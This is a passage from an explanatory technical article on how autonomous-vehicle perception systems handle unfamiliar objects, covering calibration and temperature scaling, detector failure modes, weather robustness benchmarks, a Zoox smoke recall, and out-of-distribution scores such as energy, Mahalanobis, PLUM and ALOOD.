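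Most wrong labels had low confidence. The typical confidence was 0.21 for wrong labels and 0.41 for correct ones. But confident errors occurred throughout the range of poses, and at confidences above 0.7 the 30 objects received 797 different wrong labels between them. A confidence threshold would have removed many of the errors but kept the most confident ones.

Alcorn and colleagues also tested other networks on some of the confidently mislabelled images. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs as Inception-v3 misclassified more than 99% of the images, and a detector trained on a different collection misclassified 75.5%. But the two classifiers gave the same wrong label as Inception-v3 in only 10.1% and 27.7% of their errors. All the networks had trouble with unusual poses, while the wrong label depended more on the network. A different model's error on the same object is therefore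 weak evidence about why the original model gave its label.

Training on the unusual poses helped mostly with the objects in the new training images. One network's error rate on those objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%, but its error rate on other objects from the same categories was still 89.2%. If these results carried over to driving, adding one overturned lorry to the training data would not ensure that the network recognised a different one.

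### What calibrated confidence means

Even if a classifier's confidence cannot be low for every unfamiliar object, it might be accurate on average. A classifier is well calibrated when its confidence matches the share of its predictions that are correct. For example, out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, it gets about 80 right.

Engineers often measure the disagreement with the expected calibration error (ECE). They sort predictions into groups, or bins, of similar confidence, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share that is correct:

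$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $n$ is the number of predictions, $M$ is the number of bins and $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$. Suppose a classifier labels ten objects. It gives six of them a confidence of 0.9 and gets three right, so the gap in that bin is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. It gives the other four a confidence of 0.6 and also gets three right, so accuracy is higher than confidence in that bin and the gap is 0.75 − 0.6 = 0.15. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.30.

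Calibration is measured over groups of predictions, so it can't show whether a single prediction is right. A perfectly calibrated classifier is still wrong about one in a hundred of the objects it labels with 0.99 confidence, and the scooter could be one of them. A calibrated classifier can also be useless. If 70% of objects are vehicles, a classifier that labels every object "vehicle" with 0.7 confidence has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, even though it can't distinguish vehicles from anything else.

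#### Temperature scaling

In 2017 Guo and colleagues reported that the accurate networks of the time were poorly calibrated, usually because they were too confident. On a test with 100 categories of small photographs, a 110-layer network had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 16.53%, while a much older five-layer design had 4.85%. During the training of a variant of the 110-layer network, the error rate on test images continued to fall, from 29% to 27%, even as the loss on them got worse because the network's confidences became less reliable.

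The paper recommends temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number $T$ before softmax. With $T = 5$, the inflated logits of 10, 5 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0 again, and the top confidence falls from 0.993 to 0.67. Engineers choose the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on labelled images kept out of training. Temperature scaling reduced the 110-layer network's ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%.

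The method never changes the label, since dividing all the logits by the same positive number keeps them in the same order. A scooter mislabelled as a vehicle is still labelled a vehicle, with a different confidence. Guo and colleagues also assume that the images used to choose $T$ come from the same distribution as those the network will later process.

That assumption matters because $T$ is a single number fitted to one level of accuracy. Suppose engineers fit it on daytime images, where the classifier is right 80% of the time and, after scaling, 80% confident on average. At night its accuracy drops to 50%, but its average confidence drops only to 75%. The same temperature leaves the classifier overconfident by 25 percentage points, and the vehicle can't calculate a better one on the road because it has no labelled night images.

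Temperature scaling cannot make a classifier's confidence match its accuracy on objects outside its list of categories. Every available label is wrong, so accuracy is zero, but with three categories the top confidence is always at least one third.

#### The test under changing conditions

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested calibration on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five levels of strength. They fitted the temperature only on undistorted images. Temperature scaling kept the calibration error small at low levels of distortion, but the error rose substantially at higher levels.

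On photographs in ten categories, the median ECE across the distorted sets was 0.127 without temperature scaling and 0.049 with it. A quarter of the sets had an ECE of at least 0.288 without it and at least 0.180 with it. Temperature scaling therefore reduced the error in these image tests, but an ECE of 0.18 is far from the near-agreement between confidence and accuracy that it achieves on familiar images. Averaging the outputs of ten separately trained networks did better, with a median of 0.037 and a quarter of the sets at 0.110 or more, but it requires running all ten networks.

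Scaling does not always help. When Ovadia and colleagues repeated the test on records of advertisement clicks and randomly altered some of the data, scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. They also showed images without digits to networks trained on handwritten digits, and the networks still gave high confidences under most of the methods compared.

### Do large pretrained models make fewer confident errors?

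Those experiments used networks that are small by current standards. Developers now often start from a model pretrained on a very large collection of images covering many more objects and conditions. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that this helps with some changes in familiar categories, though the improvement is less straightforward than it first appears.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three recent models, ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA, with three older ones. On familiar photographs, the recent models' confidence was lower than their accuracy justified. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.094, while an older model with 81.8% accuracy had an ECE of only 0.038.

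Distorting the photographs made the older models more overconfident, as in the earlier studies, but reduced the calibration error of the recent models. The recent models started out underconfident, and because distortion lowers accuracy more than confidence, it brought the two closer together. Much of the improvement therefore comes from two errors that partly cancel, and is not evidence that the models recognise when an image is unfamiliar.

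Correcting a model's initial underconfidence can remove this benefit. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's expected calibration error (ECE) on familiar photographs from 0.094 to 0.016, but it raised EVA's ECE by 0.034 at the strongest level of distortion. Testing only on familiar images would miss that increase. *TrustMix* (2026) proposes a calibration method intended to work better on distorted images. Fitted only on familiar images, the method had the lowest or joint-lowest calibration error on three collections of heavily distorted photographs.

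All the images in Hekler and colleagues' main comparison belonged to categories the models had been trained on. The results apply to cases like a bicycle in fog, but they don't show how the same models would classify a scooter if "scooter" were not one of their categories.

#### Models that compare images with words

Some pretrained models make the list of classes easier to extend. CLIP scores how well an image matches a written description, so an engineer can add "mobility scooter" to the descriptions without retraining the model. The softmax still covers only the descriptions someone has written, so it divides all the confidence among them even when none fits the object.

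CLIP's confidence also needs adjustment before it is informative. According to *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), CLIP's raw match scores give almost equal probabilities to all the descriptions, even when the best match is correct. A low probability may therefore reflect the scale of the scores rather than an unfamiliar object. *Shift-Aware Calibration for Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that further training on a particular task can create a mismatch between confidence and accuracy, especially for categories that were not part of that training.

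Larger vision-language models answer questions about an image in words, and their confidences can be even less informative. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 2,000 questions about everyday photographs. The model's average confidence was 0.999, but only 55.6% of its answers were correct. No threshold could have separated the right answers from the wrong ones, because practically all of them had the same confidence. This may be partly due to how the confidences were calculated, from the probabilities of the words in very short answers. A much smaller model in the same study was underconfident on another set of images, with confidences mostly between 0.37 and 0.63 and 92.2% of its answers correct.

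The causes of confident errors in these models partly resemble those in ordinary classifiers. In a manual review of 1,000 examples, *VL-Calibration* (2026) found that the main source of confident wrong answers was visual detail that the model misperceived or that was not in the image. In other cases, the model's prior expectations overrode what the image showed, as a familiar background might outweigh an unfamiliar object in an ordinary classifier.

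*OODBench* (2026) is closer to driving because some of its images come from Cityscapes and nuScenes, two collections of street scenes. It separates familiar cases from unfamiliar ones and tests models on the objects in both. On the Cityscapes images, all ten vision-language models did significantly worse on the hard unfamiliar cases than on the familiar ones. CLIP and a similar model, BLIP2, also made confident errors when judging whether an object matched a category.

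## Why are other unusual objects given low or changing confidence, or missed?

When a detector gives an unfamiliar object a confident but wrong label, the planner still receives a detection. Other unfamiliar objects get a low score, a score that fluctuates around a threshold, or no bounding box. Much of this comes from how engineers train a detector to handle everything outside its list of categories.

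### How a detector learns to ignore objects

A detector evaluates many candidate regions in each image, and most contain only road, sky or buildings, so it has to learn to reject regions as well as label them. In a common design, the training software compares each candidate region with the boxes that people drew on the image. It sets the correct answer to an object's category if the region overlaps that labelled object well enough, and to "background" if the region overlaps none.

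Suppose the training images contain mobility scooters that nobody labelled. Training then treats each one as background and raises the background logit for anything that looks like a scooter. If we include a background logit of 3 alongside the scooter's earlier logits of 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives background 0.64 and lowers vehicle from 0.67 to 0.24. At a threshold of 0.35, the detector would report nothing.

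Some detectors can reject the scooter before they classify it. Faster R-CNN, a widely used design, first scores image regions by how likely they are to contain an object of any kind, and passes only the highest-scoring ones to its classifier. If the regions containing the scooter score too low, the classifier never produces category scores for it.

A background category does not reliably filter out unknown objects either. Dhamija, Günther and colleagues (2020), in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, trained Faster R-CNN on 20 categories that did not include elephants. In a picture with elephants, it detected a cow with 0.96 confidence and a horse with 0.93. RetinaNet, which has no background category and scores each known category separately, detected a cow with 0.77 confidence.

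Researchers have noted that in detectors like Faster R-CNN, the background score is higher than the correct category's score even for familiar objects. If the software took the highest score, it would miss many ordinary cars and pedestrians, so it ignores the background score and compares each category's score with a threshold.

### Where unfamiliar objects drop out

Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) show in *NEST* at which step a detector loses unusual objects. They followed 15,704 objects from unknown categories through a detector trained on 20 categories of everyday things. They counted a box as a fit if its intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover, was at least 0.5.

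For 32.7% of the objects, no candidate box fitted. The rest each had at least one box that fitted, and the detector gave every such box a known label. For example, it labelled trucks as cars in 66% of cases. Some of these labels may have had low scores, and a threshold would have removed those.

The researchers then gave the detector an extra output, "not known", for both background and unknown objects. Wrong labels almost disappeared, but the detector found only 0.52% of the unknown objects. Another 61.1% were boxed and labelled correctly but did not make the final list of up to 100 detections per image. Patches of background took their places, with a median "not known" confidence of 0.84, compared with 0.69 for the unknown objects. Zhang and colleagues suggest that unknown objects got lower confidence because they often resemble known ones, as a zebra resembles a horse, while patches of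 background do not.

When the researchers instead chose the 100 boxes by how well each seemed to fit an object of any kind, the detector found 43.5%. It had already located most of these objects and then discarded them. The photographs showed everyday scenes, and the researchers traced only one detector design, so the proportions could be very different on a vehicle.

In street scenes, Ilyas and colleagues tested a detector trained only on known categories and counted any box on an obstacle as a success, whatever its label. On LostAndFound, a set of road-obstacle images, it found 553 of 1,928 obstacles. On the more varied set with pictures from the web, it found 445 of 731, slightly more than the 419 found by the detector with an extra category for unusual objects. But it also produced 6,772 false detections, compared with 1,222 for the detector with the extra category. A detector that draws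 boxes almost everywhere will find some unfamiliar objects, but a planner could not brake for every box.

Whether an object gets a wrong label or none depends partly on how much it resembles the categories the detector was trained on. Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025), in *FindMeIfYouCan*, found that detectors located unknown objects more easily when they were similar to known ones, but also mistook them for known ones more often. The detectors mostly ignored dissimilar objects. A Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K, a collection of driving images, produced no detection above its threshold in 59% of the images from one set of unfamiliar objects. A version trained on everyday photographs produced none in 27% of the images from the same source. The test images were general photographs, so the 59% does not measure how often a vehicle would miss objects on a road. Still, the pattern suggests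 that a mobility scooter is more likely than a mattress to get the label "bicycle", and that a detector is more likely to ignore the mattress.

Montoya and colleagues chose each detector's threshold to give the best results on familiar objects, and they note that the detectors could report more unknown objects if the thresholds were lower.

### A score that crosses the threshold

If a detector's highest confidence scores for the scooter are 0.52, 0.47 and 0.53 in three consecutive frames, and its threshold is 0.5, it reports the scooter in the first frame, misses it in the second and reports it again in the third.

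The change inside the network can be small. In a detector that scores each category separately, these confidences correspond to logits of 0.08, −0.12 and 0.12. A shadow across the seat or a few missing lidar points might be enough to lower a logit by 0.2. The same drop would reduce a confidence of 0.90 only to 0.88, and the object would still be detected. Unfamiliar objects flicker more if their scores tend to be closer to the threshold.

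If the tracker keeps a track for a few frames without a detection, the gap at 0.47 does not end the track. If it needs three consecutive detections to start a track, it would not start one from this sequence. Engineers can make the result steadier by requiring a higher score to start a track than to continue it, but a false detection that passes the higher threshold then also lasts longer.

The label can change in a similar way while the object stays on the list. If "bicycle" scores 0.52 and "vehicle" 0.51, a slight change in view can reverse their order. In Tempe, label changes also disrupted the woman's predicted path.

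A detector that misses an object in one frame may keep missing it. When Zarei and colleagues turned some of their images that had caused detection failures into short videos, the failures persisted in later frames. This is fairly weak evidence about real roads, because the video generator they used was built to keep a scene's appearance consistent, but it is a reason not to assume that the next frame will correct the error.

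### Overlapping boxes and disagreeing sensors

A detector usually produces several boxes for one object. Software removes the duplicates with non-maximum suppression. It keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box whose IoU with it exceeds a limit, and repeats this with the remaining boxes.

Removing overlapping boxes can delete a correct label. For example, a person pushing a bicycle, seen from the side, might get a "pedestrian" box 0.6 metres wide inside a "bicycle" box 1.8 metres wide, both 1.8 metres high. The boxes share 1.08 square metres and together cover 3.24, so their intersection over union (IoU), the shared area divided by the total area, is 0.33. With a limit of 0.5, the software keeps both. If the person turns slightly towards the camera and the wider box shrinks to 1 metre, the IoU rises to 0.6 and the software deletes the box with the lower score, so the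 pedestrian label is lost even if "bicycle" scores only 0.01 higher.

Some software avoids this deletion by comparing only boxes with the same label. But it can then keep two boxes for a single mobility scooter, one labelled "bicycle" and the other "vehicle", so the tracker receives two objects in one place.

Detectors for different sensors can also assign different labels to the same object. Suppose the camera detector labels a person a pedestrian at 0.60 and the lidar detector labels the same person a vehicle at 0.55. If late fusion keeps the label with the higher score, the result is "pedestrian". If glare then lowers the camera detector's score to 0.50, the result becomes "vehicle", although neither detector has changed its label. This rule also assumes that 0.60 means the same thing in both detectors, which is true only if both are well calibrated. A rule that requires the labels to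 match would either drop the object or pass it on without a category.

### Poor data or a lack of knowledge

A confidence of 0.5 can have two different causes. The data may be too poor to identify the object, as when a distant scooter covers only four lidar cells and a bicycle could have produced the same points. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more training images of scooters would not remove it. Or the data may be good, but the network has not learned enough to interpret it, as when a scooter is in clear view but resembles nothing in the training set. This is epistemic uncertainty, and suitable training data can reduce it.

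A single softmax output does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. One way to estimate them is with an ensemble of networks trained separately, typically from different random starting values. The networks should mostly agree where the training data determines the answer, but may generalise differently where it does not.

Suppose two models choose between "vehicle" and "bicycle". One gives 0.9 and 0.1, the other 0.1 and 0.9, and the average is 0.5 and 0.5. Another pair of models both give 0.5 and 0.5, so their average is the same. Mutual information shows the difference:

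$$I = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p^{(m)}), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j$$

Here $M$ is the number of models, $p^{(m)}$ is the output of model $m$ and $\bar{p}$ is the average output. $H$ is the entropy, which measures how evenly the confidence is spread. For two categories, it ranges from 0 bits when all the confidence is in one category to 1 bit when it is split equally.

Both averages have an entropy of 1 bit. In the pair that disagrees, each model's output has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. In the pair that agrees, each output has an entropy of 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0. Researchers usually attribute the 0.53 bits to a lack of knowledge, and the other pair's uncertainty to the data.

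That interpretation can be wrong. If both models label an unfamiliar scooter "vehicle" at 0.99, the mutual information is again 0 and the average is also 0.99. In the pose experiment by Alcorn and colleagues, separately trained networks sometimes gave the same wrong label, and networks of the same design trained on the same images might do so more often. Two models can also both output 0.5 because neither has learned the feature that separates the categories.

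Bad weather often involves both kinds of uncertainty. Dense fog hides parts of an object, and more training cannot recover them. If the training set also contains little fog, the network may misread the parts that remain visible.

### Tests in simulated fog, snow and sensor loss

Researchers measure the effect of bad conditions by altering recorded sensor data on a computer. Many use nuScenes, a collection of street scenes recorded with six cameras and a lidar and labelled with ten categories. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* (2026) simulates fog by changing the camera images, removing lidar points depending on their distance and weakening the lidar signal. Its simulated snow also adds false lidar points, while its simulated night affects only the cameras. Other tests remove camera images, some of the lidar's beams or all the lidar data.

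The usual score for a detector is mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how many objects the detector finds with how many of its detections are correct. *MambaFusion* (2026) compares nine detectors on an altered version of nuScenes.

| Sensors used | mAP in fog | mAP in snow |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras only (two detectors) | 27.9 and 32.8 | 5.1 and 5.7 |
| Lidar only (two detectors) | 43.8 and 24.5 | 55.9 and 27.6 |
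| Cameras and lidar (five detectors) | 53.2 to 67.0 | 52.7 to 67.1 |

Locating objects in three dimensions from images alone is hard even on a clear day, so weather does not explain all of the gap between cameras and lidar. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) lists a camera-only detector at 9.0 and a lidar-only one at 83.1 on the unaltered data of another collection, KITTI. But the same two camera-only detectors went from around 30 in fog to around 5 in snow, so the type of weather clearly affected their performance.

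Combining sensors helped but did not remove the problem. MambaFusion, the new detector in that comparison, scored 74.9 on unaltered data, 66.5 in fog and 65.2 in snow. In several tests with missing lidar points, it kept at least 99.2% of its original score. The study attributes the detector's weaker result in snow to snow degrading both sensors at once, which leaves less good data in one to compensate for the other.

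Some test designs therefore represent real weather better than others. *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection* (2026) includes tests that alter all six camera images and leave the lidar data clean, or the reverse. These tests isolate the effect of each sensor, but real snow affects both. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) also applies heavy fog, snow and motion blur to both sensors at the same time.

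Detector performance also depends on the training data. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network* trains its detectors on clean data only, so the altered data is unfamiliar to them. *Can BEV Perception Gracefully Degrade under Sensor Failures?* withholds the lidar in a quarter of its training examples and the cameras in another quarter. A good score without lidar therefore shows that the network can learn to cope with a missing sensor, but not how it would react to a fault it had never been trained on.

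Averages can hide a sudden failure. *Towards robust multimodal 3D object detection via visual foundation models* (2026) tests 27 kinds of corruption and averages each result over five levels of severity. A detector that scored 70, 70, 70, 40 and 10 would average 52, the same as one that scored 52 at every level, but it would be nearly useless at the most severe level. A falling mAP also does not show whether the detector missed objects, mislabelled them or put them in the wrong place.

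Most of this weather is simulated, but *Diffusion-Based Restoration* adds 442 samples recorded in real fog. These are a useful check because simulated fog may leave out some of the ways real fog affects a sensor.

### Heavy smoke in Las Vegas

Smoke reduces visibility much as fog does, but it can also mark an emergency that a vehicle should avoid. On 20 June 2026, an empty robotaxi owned by Amazon's subsidiary Zoox drove into heavy smoke at a fire. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* gives the location as Las Vegas.

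According to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which Zoox filed with NHTSA, the smoke obscured the scene and nobody had closed it off with cones. The vehicle entered, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed, guided by a remote operator, and first responders placed cones across two of the three lanes. Zoox identified no injuries. It recalled the software in all 105 affected vehicles and released an update on 15 July.

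Zoox describes the defect as software that "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in certain situations. This could mean that the software failed to detect the smoke, or that it detected the smoke and drove on. The agency's acknowledgement, *ADS Software May Fail to Detect and Respond to Heavy Smoke* (2026), describes a failure to detect it, but that letter is a response to Zoox's notification and does not present a separate investigation.

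The hard braking shows that the software eventually reacted to something, which could have been the smoke, a fire engine or another obstacle. Zoox also writes that the update improves an "existing capability" to detect and respond to heavy smoke, so its engineers had already considered the hazard.

Several of the mechanisms above would fit these facts. The detector might have treated the smoke as background, its score might have stayed below a threshold, or the software might have filtered out smoke on purpose, as Autoware's design does. Zoox says it investigated the root cause and discussed it with NHTSA, but the field for the cause is empty in both the report NHTSA received on 8 July and the amended version of 16 July.

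## Can the vehicle tell that an input is unfamiliar?

A driving system that flagged a mobility scooter as unfamiliar could slow down or give it more room, even without a correct label. To do this, the system needs an OOD score it can compute within a fraction of a second while driving. Researchers have proposed dozens of such scores. Four simple ones, which use logits and activations, are the basis for many of the rest.

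### Four scores

The oldest score is the highest softmax confidence, $\max_j p_j$. A low value counts as a sign that the input is unfamiliar. The classifier already computes this score, but it has every problem of softmax confidence.

The energy score uses the same logits without converting them to shares of 1:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

Large logits give a very negative energy, which counts as familiar, and small or negative logits give a high energy. The two scores can disagree completely:

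| Logits | Highest softmax confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | −2.4 |
| 10, 10, 10 | 0.33 | −11.1 |
| −8, −9, −10 | 0.67 | 7.6 |
| 10, 5, 0 | 0.993 | −10.0 |

The second input is the most doubtful of the four by softmax, because the confidence is split equally, but the most familiar by energy, because the network found strong evidence for all three categories. Neither reading is right in general, since logits of 10, 10 and 10 could come from a familiar but crowded scene or from a strange object made of familiar parts. Energy separates the first row from the third, which softmax cannot do. But multiplying the scooter's logits by five, as in the last row, makes the scooter look much more familiar by both scores.

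The other two scores use a feature vector $h$, usually from the layer just before the logits. The Mahalanobis distance compares it with the average feature vector $\mu_c$ of each category in the training data:

$$D(x) = \min_c\,(h-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h-\mu_c)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much the training features vary around their averages, so a deviation counts for less in a direction where familiar objects vary a lot. Suppose there are two uncorrelated features, with variances of 4 and 0.25. An object 2 units from the average in the first feature has a distance of $2^2/4 = 1$, while an object 2 units from the average in the second has a distance of $2^2/0.25 = 16$.

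This works well if each category forms a single oval cloud. If "vehicle" includes cars and lorries, its features may form two clouds with the average in the empty space between them, and a strange object that lands in that gap would look typical. The nearest-neighbour distance avoids the problem by comparing the object with individual training examples:

$$r_k(x) = \lVert h - h_{(k)} \rVert$$

Here $h_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th closest feature vector from the training data. With $k = 5$, one odd training example near the object is not enough to make the object look familiar. According to *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026), this plain distance gave the best results available when researchers introduced it in 2022.

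Searching the training data takes time and memory, and Mahalanobis distances can also be slow. *Vendi Novelty Scores for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Pasarkar and Dieng, 2026) timed several scores on a network with 1,000 categories. The network took 0.59 milliseconds per image with a logit-based score and 64.66 with a Mahalanobis-type score. The Mahalanobis-type score takes longer as the number of categories grows, so it would be much faster in a driving system with ten. The paper's own score, which measures how much an object would add to the diversity of the training features, took 0.78 milliseconds and worked as well with 1% of the training images as with all of them.

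### How researchers grade a score

Engineers turn a score into an alarm by setting a threshold, commonly the one at which the system accepts 95% of familiar objects and flags the other 5%. FPR95 ("false positive rate at 95% true positive rate") is the share of *unfamiliar* objects that the system also accepts at that threshold. "Positive" here means familiar, so an FPR95 of 24% means that the system fails to flag 24% of the unfamiliar objects.

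The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar object scores as more unfamiliar than a randomly chosen familiar one, so it does not depend on one threshold. Suppose four familiar objects have distances of 1, 2, 3 and 6, and two unfamiliar ones have distances of 4 and 7. The unfamiliar object has the larger distance in seven of the eight possible pairs, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 87.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

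Lee and colleagues, who reported the giraffe example, computed all four scores on one camera detector trained on BDD100K, a collection of driving images. The unfamiliar objects came from two collections of everyday photographs, MS-COCO and OpenImages. The last row shows their own score, PLUM.

| Score | AUROC, MS-COCO | AUROC, OpenImages | FPR95, MS-COCO | FPR95, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
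| Softmax confidence | 75.9 | 77.1 | 80.8 | 79.0 |
| Energy | 77.5 | 79.2 | 60.0 | 56.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 88.1 | 87.1 | 57.0 | 59.5 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.1 | 90.8 | 42.5 | 39.4 |
| PLUM | 95.1 | 97.5 | 24.4 | 13.9 |

The feature-based scores did better here, but the ranking doesn't carry over to other detectors and test sets. When the same researchers used a detector trained on everyday photographs, the Mahalanobis score's AUROC fell to 58.0 and 55.4, little better than guessing and well below softmax. In Pasarkar and Dieng's tests on whole images, the nearest-neighbour distance had an AUROC of 93.7 on close-up textures but 57.5 on new categories that closely resembled the familiar ones, which is closer to the case of a scooter among bicycles.

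In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 scores for detecting unfamiliar inputs on 56 versions of one network that differed only in their training. No score was best in every case. Averaged over the scores, detection improved with the network's accuracy up to 76%, the accuracy of the version with ordinary training, then declined slightly in versions that more elaborate training had made more accurate. An engineer who retrains a vehicle's classifier to make it more accurate therefore has to retest how well it detects unfamiliar inputs, because detection may have got worse.

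### Comparing a box with similar boxes

Most of this research concerns whole images, but a vehicle needs a score for each object. PLUM adapts the Mahalanobis distance to detected boxes. It takes the features inside a box from the last layer before the layers that serve only the known categories, averages them and scales the result to a standard length. It then measures the distance from that result to the nearest category average.

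That distance depends on the box as well as the object. With one threshold for all boxes, it flagged between 0% and 36.6% of familiar BDD100K objects as unfamiliar, depending on the box's size and whether it touched the edge of the image. Small boxes and boxes at the edge had the most false alarms. On a vehicle, these boxes would contain distant pedestrians or cars passing out of view.

PLUM therefore compares a box only with familiar boxes of a similar size and the same contact with the edge. There are four size levels, which makes eight groups. Within each group it corrects for the remaining effect of size and then ranks the box:

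$$u = \frac{1 + m}{n + 1}$$

Here $n$ is the number of familiar reference boxes in the group, and $m$ is the number of those that look at least as unusual as the new box. If $m$ is 12 and $n$ is 999, $u$ is 13/1,000, or 0.013. At a 5% limit, the system would flag the new box because 0.013 is below 0.05. With this ranking, the false alarm rate on BDD100K stayed between 2.6% and 5.8% in every group.

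If a new box around a familiar object is statistically interchangeable with the reference boxes, the chance that the ranking flags it as unfamiliar is provably at most the chosen limit. Lee and colleagues took the reference boxes from the training images, so the guarantee weakens when a car drives in fog or in a new city, where familiar objects no longer look like the references.

In the test sets, the familiar objects came from a vehicle's camera and the unfamiliar ones from ordinary photographs, so a score could do well just by telling the two styles of picture apart. To check this, the researchers scored boxes that contained no detected object, where a score that responded only to objects would have an AUROC of 50. With the BDD100K detector, the AUROC stayed within 6 points of 50, so picture style probably explains little of the 95.1 and 97.5. With the other detector, it reached 73.5 on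 OpenImages, so the score there partly separated the image collections themselves.

PLUM also accepted a zebra that resembled a horse. Like every score attached to a bounding box, it cannot flag an object that the detector misses.

### Lidar objects and sentences

*ALOOD* (Kösel, Schreiber and colleagues, 2026) uses the text half of CLIP, a pretrained model that matches images with descriptions, to help detect unfamiliar objects in lidar data. The method leaves the lidar detector unchanged and trains a few small layers on top. For each familiar object in the training data, the software generates a sentence such as "This object is a pedestrian", sometimes adding the object's position, dimensions and heading. CLIP turns the sentence into a list of numbers, and the new layers learn to turn the object's lidar features into a similar list.

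On the road, the system compares an object's list, $v$, with one stored list $t_i$ for each known category:

$$s = \lVert v \rVert \cdot \max_i \cos(v, t_i)$$

The cosine measures how closely the two lists point in the same direction. A low $s$ means the object matches no known category well. The score includes the first factor, the length of $v$, because this length tended to differ for unfamiliar objects, and the cosine alone separated them poorly from known ones. The vehicle doesn't need to run CLIP, and nobody has to write a description of the unfamiliar object.

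Kösel and colleagues tested the method on nuScenes. They treated nine classes outside the detector's list as unfamiliar and trained only on scenes that contained none of them. They used two versions of the same detector, one dividing the lidar points into small blocks and the other into vertical columns.

| Score | AUROC, blocks | FPR95, blocks | AUROC, columns | FPR95, columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
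| Softmax confidence | 88.9 | 44.6 | 90.4 | 46.0 |
| Energy | 82.2 | 73.8 | 78.8 | 89.2 |
| Training on rescaled objects | 89.0 | 37.0 | 84.2 | 66.7 |
| ALOOD | 90.2 | 37.3 | 91.2 | 38.8 |

ALOOD's AUROC is about one point higher than that of plain softmax confidence, and ALOOD misses fewer unfamiliar objects at the usual threshold. Energy, which beat softmax on the camera detector, did much worse here. The third row shows results for an earlier method that trains on familiar objects stretched or shrunk to odd sizes. It worked with one version of the detector and failed with the other.

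Much of ALOOD's advantage came from the bounding box's position and dimensions. Removing them from its inputs raised the FPR95 in the first version from 37.3 to 46.4, slightly worse than softmax. PLUM instead removes the effect of box size. The difference makes sense because a lidar box is measured in metres, so a pedestrian four metres long is odd, while the size of a camera box depends mostly on how far away the object is.

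These tests used real street scenes with real unfamiliar objects in them, which makes them closer to driving than PLUM's.

### Training with objects that do not belong

All the scores so far use a detector trained only on familiar objects. Outlier exposure adds unfamiliar examples to the training. In its original form, the network still has only its known categories, but training rewards it for spreading its confidence equally when the example belongs to none of them:

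$$L = L_{\text{familiar}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{outlier}}, \qquad L_{\text{outlier}} = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} \ln p_j$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the outliers count. For the scooter's confidences of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, the outlier loss is 1.41. It falls to its minimum of 1.10 when each confidence is one third. The choice of outliers matters a great deal. When Hein and colleagues used the same idea with images of noise, it hardly changed the network's confidence in photographs of unfamiliar objects.

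Ilyas and colleagues instead gave the detector an extra category made up of artificial objects. They asked ChatGPT for things that would be unusual in a street and got a list of 90, mostly household items and animals. They then used an image generator to add these to NuImages street scenes, either in place of a real object or on an empty stretch of road.

When asked to replace a car with a penguin, the generator sometimes produced a different car. Training on those images would have taught the detector that cars are unfamiliar. The researchers therefore checked every edit with a second detector, which searches for objects named in a written prompt. It tightened the bounding boxes, discarded empty ones and caught 1,307 regenerated cars, where the researchers restored the original image. The finished set contained 15,604 artificial objects and 82,197 familiar ones.

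The detector found most of the real obstacles in the first test set. In LostAndFound, it found 1,245 of 1,928 obstacles but also made 2,565 false detections. The version trained without artificial objects found 553 obstacles, and VOS, an older method that generates unfamiliar *features* rather than images, found 334. VOS changes how a detector classifies a box but not whether it draws one, so it can't recover objects that the detector treats as background.

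The extra category reduced accuracy on familiar objects. The mean average precision fell from 40.8 to 38.8, and the average precision for bicycles fell from 35.8 to 32.3. Bicycles were rare in the training data, and the generator had painted over some of them. Using a quarter of the artificial objects gave most of the benefit with almost no loss of accuracy, which seems better for a vehicle that has to recognise cyclists.

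A detector with such a category might recognise only the 90 things on the list. To test this, Ilyas and colleagues removed the 20 that also appeared in the test images and retrained the detectors. One detector lost at most 1.5 points. Another lost 3.6 points on LostAndFound, but it lost 4.1 when they instead removed 20 things that appeared in none of the test sets. The variety of the list seems to have mattered more than whether it included the objects in the test images.

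### Ten alarms a second

If a vehicle has 20 familiar objects in view and processes 10 frames a second, it scores 200 objects a second. A threshold that flags 5% of familiar objects would then raise 10 false alarms every second.

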